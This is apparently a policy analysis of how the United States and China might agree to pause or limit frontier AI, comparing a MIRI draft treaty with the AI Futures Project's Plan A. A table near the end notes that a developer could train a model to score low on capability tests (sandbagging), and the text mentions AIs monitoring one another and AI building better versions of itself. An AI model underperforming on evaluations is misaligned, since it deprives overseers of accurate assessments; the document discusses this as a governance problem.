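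The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds that it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no standards for who may act as an auditor. The companies choose and pay their own auditors and may keep the results secret. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can decide the extent of their own oversight. The government might still pursue a signatory for deceiving the public if the company claimed to have passed an audit that never took place.

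None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may advance, and none depends on what China does. They might help mutual restraint indirectly, because auditors who already worked inside the laboratories could later check whether companies were complying with a limit on training.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

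### China's power to stop and its difficulty in proving it

Beijing can stop a company quickly. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. The next year the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. Xi has no term limit, so an election is also less likely to undo a Chinese promise than an American one.

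The 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, which uses specialised machines to earn digital currency, is a closer parallel because it targeted a kind of computing. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer, then returned to about a fifth by the autumn, probably because some miners had gone underground. A large training run for frontier AI would be harder to hide because it needs thousands of closely connected chips, while mining machines can work separately in many buildings. Still, the estimate suggests that an order from Beijing does not guarantee that every machine stops.

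Foreigners would struggle to confirm that China had kept a promise to pause AI development. If an American company broke a pause, its employees, journalists, lawsuits or congressional investigators could expose it. China has no free press or independent courts to do the same. In 2023 it widened its anti-espionage law, and police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors. Outside auditors could hardly work under such conditions unless the government explicitly protected them. An American promise is therefore easier to check, though a Chinese one may be easier to maintain, and a credible promise needs both qualities.

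China's central government may not know everything that happens in the country. Provincial leaders compete for growth, and officials who host data centres or promising companies have reason to protect them. Official statistics revised in 2015 showed that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported. In 2025 Xi complained that every province seemed to want the same industries, including AI and computing power. Private laboratories also compete, and each would suspect the others of continuing restricted work with a local government's help.

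A long halt would set back China's drive for self-reliance in chips. In 2024 China set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Huawei and its suppliers need customers to buy their imperfect chips now so that the companies can make better ones later, and AI developers are among the most important of these customers. A pause that left existing models in use would preserve part of this demand, because running models also requires chips, but a freeze on chip production would threaten the whole plan.

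Open models also limit what China can promise. Beijing can forbid the next release, but it cannot recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded or stop them from improving it. Chinese companies also use open models to win foreign users who might not trust a service run from China. Washington has a milder version of the same problem. Bessent told the House committee that he wanted more open models too.

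For the Chinese Communist Party, self-preservation could outweigh these interests. The Center for American Progress argues that the Party puts its own rule first, and that an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten that rule. But if Chinese leaders expect the danger to come from an American laboratory, they have more reason to demand American restraint than to practise their own.

### What people tell pollsters

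Public opinion affects the American win-set through elections. The figure that advocates of a ban cite most often comes from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. The AI Policy Institute, a research group that supports regulation, published newer results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Three reports also cover newer media polls: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, on a Reuters/Ipsos survey; and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago.

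| Sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
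| AI Policy Institute | Same | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | The pace of AI, and competition with China | Slow down but do not stop; most want the US to develop AI faster than China |
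| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Developing AI safely and responsibly, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026, adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines two opinions, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only the second group holds the view that Roussel and colleagues attribute to all 64 per cent. Respondents had first read a short description of superhuman AI,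 so many were judging something they had just learned about. In the same survey, the share who wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe was also 64 per cent.

In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards, although the ban was explicitly temporary in both cases. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, which may explain part of the 82 per cent. The safest conclusion is that most Americans want stricter control of AI, and that many would accept something much milder than a pause.

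Mentioning China also seems to change the answers. Respondents chose safety by 50 points when Reuters and Ipsos asked them to weigh it against staying ahead of "the rest of the world", but most wanted the United States to be faster when CBS named China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did. Because the polls asked different questions of different people, the effect of the word "China" could be larger or smaller than it looks.

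Someone can consistently want AI to slow down and want America to stay ahead of China, if China slows down too. None of these poll questions covers that case. Pollsters could find out how much China's participation matters to people by asking half of a sample about a slowdown that China had joined and that was subject to inspection, and the other half about one that China had refused to join.

There appears to be no Chinese survey on a pause to compare with the American ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample leaned towards educated people in cities, some of whom may have hesitated to criticise a national priority. People can also be enthusiastic about AI products and still fear superintelligence, so the figure is weak evidence of whether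 Chinese people would accept a limit on the most advanced systems.

### Congress after the November elections

The bill by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence entered the debate over what Congress should do after the elections of 3 November 2026. Early that month Representative Ansari, an original sponsor, called for a pause and a ban at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1", The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them. Ansari shared his essay and added that action "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported.

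The House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that takes at least 10²⁵ operations to train until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. By Epoch AI's estimates, the threshold would cover GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max but not Kimi K2.5. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

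According to The Standard, the pause would end when an American department was ready, regardless of what China had done, so the bill proposes unilateral restraint. If *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) is right that Democrats won both chambers, the bill has a better chance of a hearing in January. But both versions were still in committee, and Trump could veto the bill. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

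Landes reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November and that about 33 restrictive ones passed, mainly because voters were concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Such votes could slow the growth of American compute without anyone asking China for anything in return.

Milder laws have more bipartisan support. In September Ted Cruz, the Republican head of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to advance a bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to test models with government experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that three Republicans joined a House letter asking for AI legislation. A testing law would give the government some of the powers that a later agreement with China would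 need, though it would not slow development by itself.

### Making a promise harder to break

A law would be the most useful remedy on the American side. It would bind the companies and remove the antitrust problem, and repealing it would take both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Congress could answer Johnson's objection by passing a limit that took effect only after inspectors confirmed that China had imposed the same one. Much would depend on who confirmed this. For example, Congress required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was keeping the nuclear deal, and Trump stopped certifying seven months before he withdrew the United States from it.

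Outside auditors could help prove compliance if the companies did not choose them. Beijing would have little reason to believe an auditor paid by OpenAI, and Washington would have even less reason to believe one that answered to the Chinese state. Each government could approve some members of a joint team or accept inspectors from a third country. The auditors' task would also have to change. The Accord's auditors examine whether safety controls work, but a pause needs auditors who can establish that no forbidden training is taking place.

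An antitrust waiver would let American companies slow down together before Congress agreed on a full law. It should be narrow, because companies that meet to discuss training limits could also discuss prices or ways to keep out smaller competitors, which is the capture Bessent fears. The waiver could cover only the size and timing of training runs, require officials to attend the meetings, and expire on a set date. It would do nothing about China unless the companies' agreement depended on Chinese limits.

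Companies could reduce their losses from a pause by paying into a common fund. The fund would support safety research during the pause and lend money to members that could not meet their debts, such as the hypothetical company that was $10 billion short. A member that left early would forfeit its contribution. But the largest loans would go to the companies that had borrowed most, which would reward them for the commitments that made a pause difficult.

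Automatic penalties would spare governments from having to decide whether to punish a cheat, which they may be reluctant to do during a crisis. In the first row of the earlier worked example, a joint pause was worth 0.50 to each country and racing alone was worth 0.70. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must be at least 0.40, or two-fifths of the value of winning the race safely, to remove the temptation. A large enough fine might deter a company, because its gain from cheating is mostly money, but a government that expects superintelligence to determine its future would probably pay the fine and continue.

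Someone must also be able to enforce the penalty for breaking a promise. Under the Iran deal, United Nations sanctions were to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise, so no veto could stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. If Washington and Beijing each placed a deposit with a third country in advance, the penalty would be easier to collect, but neither is likely to hand over anything worth two-fifths of the value of a safe victory.

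## What draft agreements for a full halt require

Laws, auditors and deposits can protect a promise only if its terms are clear, and two groups have written detailed terms for restricting AI development. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

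Drafts like these are good evidence of what a halt would require, because drafting a clause means deciding details such as who may enter a building or how many chips a person may own without reporting them. They give little reason to think governments would agree. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and the AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

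### A ceiling below existing models

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but forbids training any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

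The table compares the ceiling with known models, using figures from the draft and from Epoch AI. The last column shows how long after a model's release a permitted run could match it if training methods kept improving threefold a year.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the ceiling | Years until a permitted run could match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 1.0 |
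| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5.7 |

Nobody could legally repeat any of these training runs. A developer that obeyed the ceiling in December 2026 could probably build something as good as DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, but not as good as GPT-5. New models built under the ceiling would therefore be much less capable than the ones people already use.

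Scher and colleagues set the limit on the size of training runs this low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because they want a safety margin in case training methods improve. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but a test can reveal a dangerous ability only after someone has built the system, and governments would then have to control its use as well as its training.

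The last column also shows why a ceiling alone would not last. If research continued at its usual pace, permitted runs would reach the level of GPT-5 in under four years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step. Another discovery of that size would shorten the time to about two years.

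### Who would decide and who would inspect

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it acted. Other powerful states could join later. A technical body under the council would track chips, check how people use them and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

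A company planning a run between the two thresholds would have to hand over its training code, its training data and an estimate of the compute it needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the company used only training methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical tools or self-driving cars.

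This goes far beyond anything either government has discussed. The lower threshold is about 6,600 times smaller than the run that produced GPT-5, so Chinese officials would examine the code of fairly modest American projects, and American officials would do the same in China. To limit the exposure, the draft would keep inspectors from taking data away, but many training methods are simple enough for an inspector to memorise.

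Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan has not signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons either, yet considers itself bound by it and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement. They propose a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

### Finding the chips

Countries could evade the limits on training by hiding large clusters of chips, so each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip), register it and place it in a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies could still own and rent out their chips, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop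 making AI chips.

At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table shows the same calculation for larger clusters, along with the draft's assessment of how easily governments could find them.

| H100s in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach the ceiling | Time to repeat GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 132 years |
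| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 21 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 11 weeks |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 8 days |

The larger clusters would take longer than these times suggest, because chips lose time passing data to one another. The times still show that inspectors would have two separate tasks, finding hidden clusters and monitoring declared ones. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling within two weeks, but it would need years to produce anything near the frontier, so governments would have time to look for it. A declared site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but it could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon and repeat GPT-5's training in about a week.

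At large sites, someone must be able to tell within days whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one, so occasional visits would be too slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could immediately start checking where chips are if they can enter the data centres. Devices built into chips could eventually do some of this remotely. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to need two to five more years of development, so their draft relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access.

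A register of every important cluster would also be a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman identify this kind of exposure as the main obstacle to arms control, but Scher and colleagues see it partly as an advantage, because a government could more easily disable the chips of a rival that broke the agreement. Each side would have to accept that its own data centres were equally vulnerable.

### Policing research

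Better methods would undermine any fixed ceiling, so the draft also bans research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think such bans are normally a bad idea but that this one is necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview these people, gather intelligence on their activities and protect whistleblowers.

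The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with just as large a workforce, which is a reason for caution, although the draft AI agreement includes inspections and interviews that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lacked. AI researchers also need no laboratory or dangerous material, and could develop an idea on a computing cluster too small to require declaration.

Checks on medium-sized runs would help, since inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would know that someone had done forbidden research. But a state that planned to cheat would keep its best methods out of declared runs. The research ban could still slow progress a great deal, because researchers could no longer publish their results, test them at scale or build a company on them, though nobody has measured how large the effect would be. If the ban halved the yearly rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, permitted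 runs would take nearly eight years to match GPT-5, instead of four.

### Countries outside the agreement

The draft starts with the United States and China but is meant to include nearly all countries, because other developers might catch up within a couple of years if only those two halted. If the United States halted alone, Chinese developers might catch up in about six months. Scher and colleagues base both estimates on how far the next developers trail in published comparisons of models. The estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say that getting from there to superintelligence could take any length of time.

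The draft would slow followers down by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines to states that stayed out. Members would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that still refused to join would face sanctions, and if one of them came close to superintelligence, members could disrupt its project. The draft's commentary compares a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass nuclear exchange, which implies that members might consider force.

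The United States and China control or influence enough of the chip supply to make much of this work. The hardest case would be a nuclear-armed state that refused to join, since threatening its data centres could start a war, which the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

### Plan A's slower path

Plan A stops new models only briefly. According to a summary in the Japanese trade press, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the two governments halt the development of new models in 2029 while people continue to use existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium, and development resumes under its control. AI is allowed to become as capable as top human experts but no more. From 2035 the parties hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment, and in 2040 they begin to let it advance to superintelligence.

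Without a deal, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030, so the plan would delay it by about ten years. The project puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 to 30 per cent. It does not expect whoever is leading the race to be far ahead or to slow down alone.

The plan depends on separating two kinds of data centre. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the same group, describes both. One kind would only run approved models for customers. The other would allow training and experiments, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure that companies logged everything they did there. Almost all code, experiments and results would be public. Anyone could buy computing time at these sites and study the newest models.

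The models would stay secret, because a thief who copied one could use it in a hidden project. To protect them, the research sites would be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data per second, and the public could inspect everything that left. Sending out a model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days even if the thief used the whole connection. If the thief hid the model in 1 per cent of the traffic, it would take more than three years.

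Training methods are much smaller and would leak easily. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under full openness. That would fall to about 47 per cent if researchers worked behind a security barrier and auditors published censored reports, and to 14 per cent if nobody could leave or communicate. The AI Futures Project still prefers full openness because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Under full openness, outside experts could find mistakes in a company's safety case, and a company would gain little from a risky new method because its competitors would get it immediately.

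Verifying a complete halt requires less access than auditing training runs. During the roughly six months of 2029 without large-scale research, the governments in the scenario could rely on physical inspections and declarations of compute, without seeing anyone's methods. Once training resumes, auditors need to see much more of each run to judge whether it is safe.

### What each draft asks for

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
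|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | New models briefly, then any advance beyond top human experts |
| When | As soon as governments agree | 2029 |
| How long | Until it is safe to resume, possibly decades | About six months for new models, and until 2040 for superintelligence |
| What the United States gives up | Its chance to extend its lead | Most of its secret methods, and so much of its lead |
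| What China gives up | Its chance to catch up by training larger models | Secret development and exclusive control of its research sites |
| What members receive | Safety from a rival's superintelligence, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Shared research, and computing power for third countries |
| How it ends | The council agrees that the dangers are under control | Governments relax the limit once alignment is reliable |

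The MIRI draft's limit is much easier to check than Plan A's because inspectors can compare a training run with a number. Plan A would require them to decide whether a model was better than a top human expert. AI already exceeds experts at some tasks and trails them at others, so the two governments could easily disagree about when a model had reached that limit.

### Who gains from a freeze

The United States would keep part of its lead in AI under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, although they concede that it would cede the lead. American companies could keep using their best existing models, and Chinese companies could never legally train new ones to match them. The limit for improving old models is 10²³ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. American laboratories would also keep roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so they could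 run roughly 16 times as many copies of a model for science or business.

The United States would lose the prospect of getting further ahead. China would receive an equal vote on the council, a real concession to the weaker party. The draft's export controls also mainly target countries that stay outside the agreement, so China could ask Washington to relax the present chip controls in return for signing. But the draft does not set an amount of compute or money that would make up for the freeze.

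Under Plan A, companies around the world would learn the methods of American laboratories, and dozens would catch up with the frontier. This would make the deal more attractive to China and less attractive to the companies that paid for the research. The two sides would still be unequal, because a country with more chips can run more experiments with the same methods. The plan would therefore also spread computing power and robot production to third countries.

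The scenario compensates Americans with economic growth. ITmedia reports that in it AI does about 85 per cent of work by 2035, the economy grows by around 100 per cent a year, and the government pays every citizen about $1 million a year. Paying some 340 million people that much would take $340 trillion a year, more than ten times current US output. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. But a senator voting in 2029 would have to give up an existing US lead in exchange for payments of that size, which depend entirely on the forecast.

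The two plans therefore have different weaknesses. A freeze is easier for Washington to accept but gives Beijing a lasting grievance, like Japan's over the naval ratio. Shared research would give Beijing more reason to stay in the agreement, but it would also narrow the gap between the two sides, and in Gan's model closer rivals need cheaper monitoring. Neither draft takes the middle course of letting China catch up partway under inspection.

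### If one side leaves

Both halts would last much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example, so each needs some way to prevent a country from gaining an advantage by breaking the deal. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would put its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose the machines it needed to win. This might deter a government that was thinking calmly, but it would also give both sides a reason to strike first if they believed the deal was about to collapse.

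Plan A also lets the stock of chips grow while the limits hold, which Forethought warns would be "dry tinder". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, takes this objection seriously in *Additional research for Plan A* and suggests a version that would hold AI back mainly by limiting chips instead of methods. He says this version would be easier to enforce than the published plan.

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher agreement that would require governments to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to restart might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The team chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and to rely on inspectors to catch violations in time. Keeping the chips makes the agreement much less costly, but also much easier to break.

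### Deciding when to restart

If a halt is to last until AI is safe, someone has to decide when it is safe. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. Since the council acts only by consensus, either country could presumably block a restart.

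A double veto reduces the chance of approving an unsafe system. Suppose each government's experts would approve a safe system 80 per cent of the time and wrongly approve an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and both must agree, they approve a safe system 64 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 4 per cent of the time. If either government could restart alone, the figures would be 96 and 36 per cent.

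Repeated votes weaken this protection. If the experts reconsidered an unsafe system every year, and each vote were independent, they would have about a one-in-three chance of approving it at least once in ten years. Experts in both countries would also rely on much the same evidence, so they would often make the same mistake. The second veto would therefore help less than the example suggests.

The veto also carries a political risk. A government that expected to lose the race after a restart could keep finding the evidence inadequate, and its rival could not easily prove bad faith. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. A government facing a permanent veto would have one more reason to leave the agreement and build one.

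Plan A gives more detail on the research that should come before a restart. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, developers would first build systems in which independently trained AIs watch one another. They would then try to make honest AIs as capable as top experts and use large numbers of them to find methods whose safety people could understand or even prove. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

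It is less clear who would judge the results. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it has no real decision procedures. The objection is fair, because the two governments would have to agree on which capabilities were too dangerous, which methods to ban and when to accept some risk. Publishing all the research would give them better evidence, but they could still want different things. The MIRI draft has a voting rule with loose conditions, while Plan A has a detailed research programme but no clear vote. A workable agreement would need both a clear voting rule and a detailed research programme, and the governments would have to settle them before either knew whom a restart would favour.

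### Starting without the political will

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing it, so they propose introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, but a leader could understand the argument and still doubt it, or fear China more than superintelligence.

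The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 would resemble such a first stage if the two governments used them. Registering the largest data centres could come next. In one version the draft mentions, countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. Starting with the largest sites would suit inspectors, who could find them anyway, but it would give a government that meant to cheat more time to hide the smaller ones.

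The full agreement could also become harder to verify while governments build the confidence to sign it. Factories keep making chips, which spread to more places, and each improvement in methods lets a smaller cluster do dangerous work. Scher and colleagues think their limits would be enough if governments adopted them soon, but warn that later advances could make them inadequate. Governments could prepare now by training inspectors and recording where new chips go, neither of which requires them to stop a training run.

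## Limiting only superintelligence and automated AI research

The MIRI draft would forbid training runs of a size that companies passed years ago, and Plan A would stop every new model for about six months. A narrower agreement would let the United States and China keep building and selling most frontier AI. They would hold back only from a step that both have reason to fear, which could be superintelligence itself or the automated AI research that might produce it before anyone could respond.

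### Why a smaller limit might be easier to accept

Companies and armed forces already benefit greatly from AI that is far short of superintelligence. Under a narrow limit, American developers could keep their customers, and China could keep releasing open models and putting AI into its factories and hospitals. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep The Future Human* that specialised tools can greatly speed up medicine and physics by helping existing scientists. He accepts that more general systems might do this faster.

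The earlier worked example roughly shows how much a narrow limit could help. With a winner-takes-all prize and a 15 per cent risk, each country would keep a joint pause if it judged a catastrophe at least 2.33 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold leaves out the benefits lost during the pause. If a full halt deprived each country of products and services worth 0.1 of a safe win, the threshold would rise to 3.0. If a narrow limit deprived each of only 0.02, the threshold would be 2.47. Narrowing the limit further could lower the threshold to 2.33 but no further, because a country that broke the agreement could still win the whole prize. Roussel and colleagues, who model a moratorium on superintelligence alone, write that the room for one still appears limited.

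The limit would also affect the two sides differently. Once AI can do research, the number of researchers a laboratory has depends on its chips. American laboratories, with roughly 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, could run roughly 16 times as many AI researchers. A limit on automated research would take away Washington's best chance of turning its chips into a decisive lead. That should appeal to Beijing, but an American official who expects to win the race would see it as a large concession.

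### What the published appeals ask for

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the statement in full.

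Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it only demands adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", though a developer who satisfied both scientists and the public could go ahead. The Statement does not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would recognise superintelligence in time to prevent it.

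The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which concerns automated research, warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to use them yet. In June, Anthropic had similarly asked for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, The Decoder reports, and OpenAI had asked for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo.

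The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By that evening, the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. None of the prominent signatories he lists is from a Chinese company.

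In September, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the danger that the letter describes. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The researchers want governments to find ways to "pace and constrain scale-ups of automated AI R&D". A government could, for example, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs. The researchers want governments to prepare such powers now and use them as the evidence comes in. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers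 by slowing every company except a favourite.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposed a fixed trigger for a pause in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026). A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic benchmarks, would declare that the intelligence explosion was about to begin. The United States would promise in advance to respond by pausing frontier development for a month and hosting a convention to draft treaties. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates.

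MacAskill's plan avoids the waiting problem because the United States would move first, and a month would use up only part of a seven-month lead. But he expects the United States to keep the final say, so China would be heard without having an equal vote. He also concedes that the plan suits only an intelligence explosion that takes months or years. If it took weeks, it might be well under way before the delegates arrived.

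### Recognising the line before crossing it

Nobody can be certain that a system is superintelligent until it exists, and by then a prohibition has failed. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. The Future of Life Institute's announcement defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". Roussel and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which AI must greatly exceed people in virtually all economically relevant domains. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. A system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks and did badly at the rest would meet the Institute's definition but not that of Roussel and colleagues.

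A workable rule would therefore need earlier signs. The table compares four of them, using invented rules.

| Sign | Example of a rule | Who could measure it | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Inspectors at large sites | Use better methods, or keep improving an old model |
| Measured capability | No system better than top experts at AI research | Testers with access to the model | Test less thoroughly, or train the model to score low |
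| Share of research done without human direction | AI directs no more than a quarter of research | The company, or auditors inside it | Have staff approve AI decisions without examining them |
| Compute spent on internal research | No more than 1% of chips run AI researchers | Auditors who can see every job | Record research as customer work, or rent chips elsewhere |

Training compute is the easiest quantity to count, but a limit on it would fail when it mattered most. To allow current products, the limit would have to be above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, training methods would become about 59,000 times as efficient in a year, instead of three times, and the limit would restrain almost nothing.

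Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear, but Rendall and colleagues consider current assessments of AI capability imprecise, unscientific and frequently wrong. Metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, may not exist at all. A proposed framework for governing frontier AI relied on them, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet developed them.

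A limit on research compute would have to be very strict. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. If the number were two million, 1 per cent of the compute would still be enough to run the equivalent of 20,000, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

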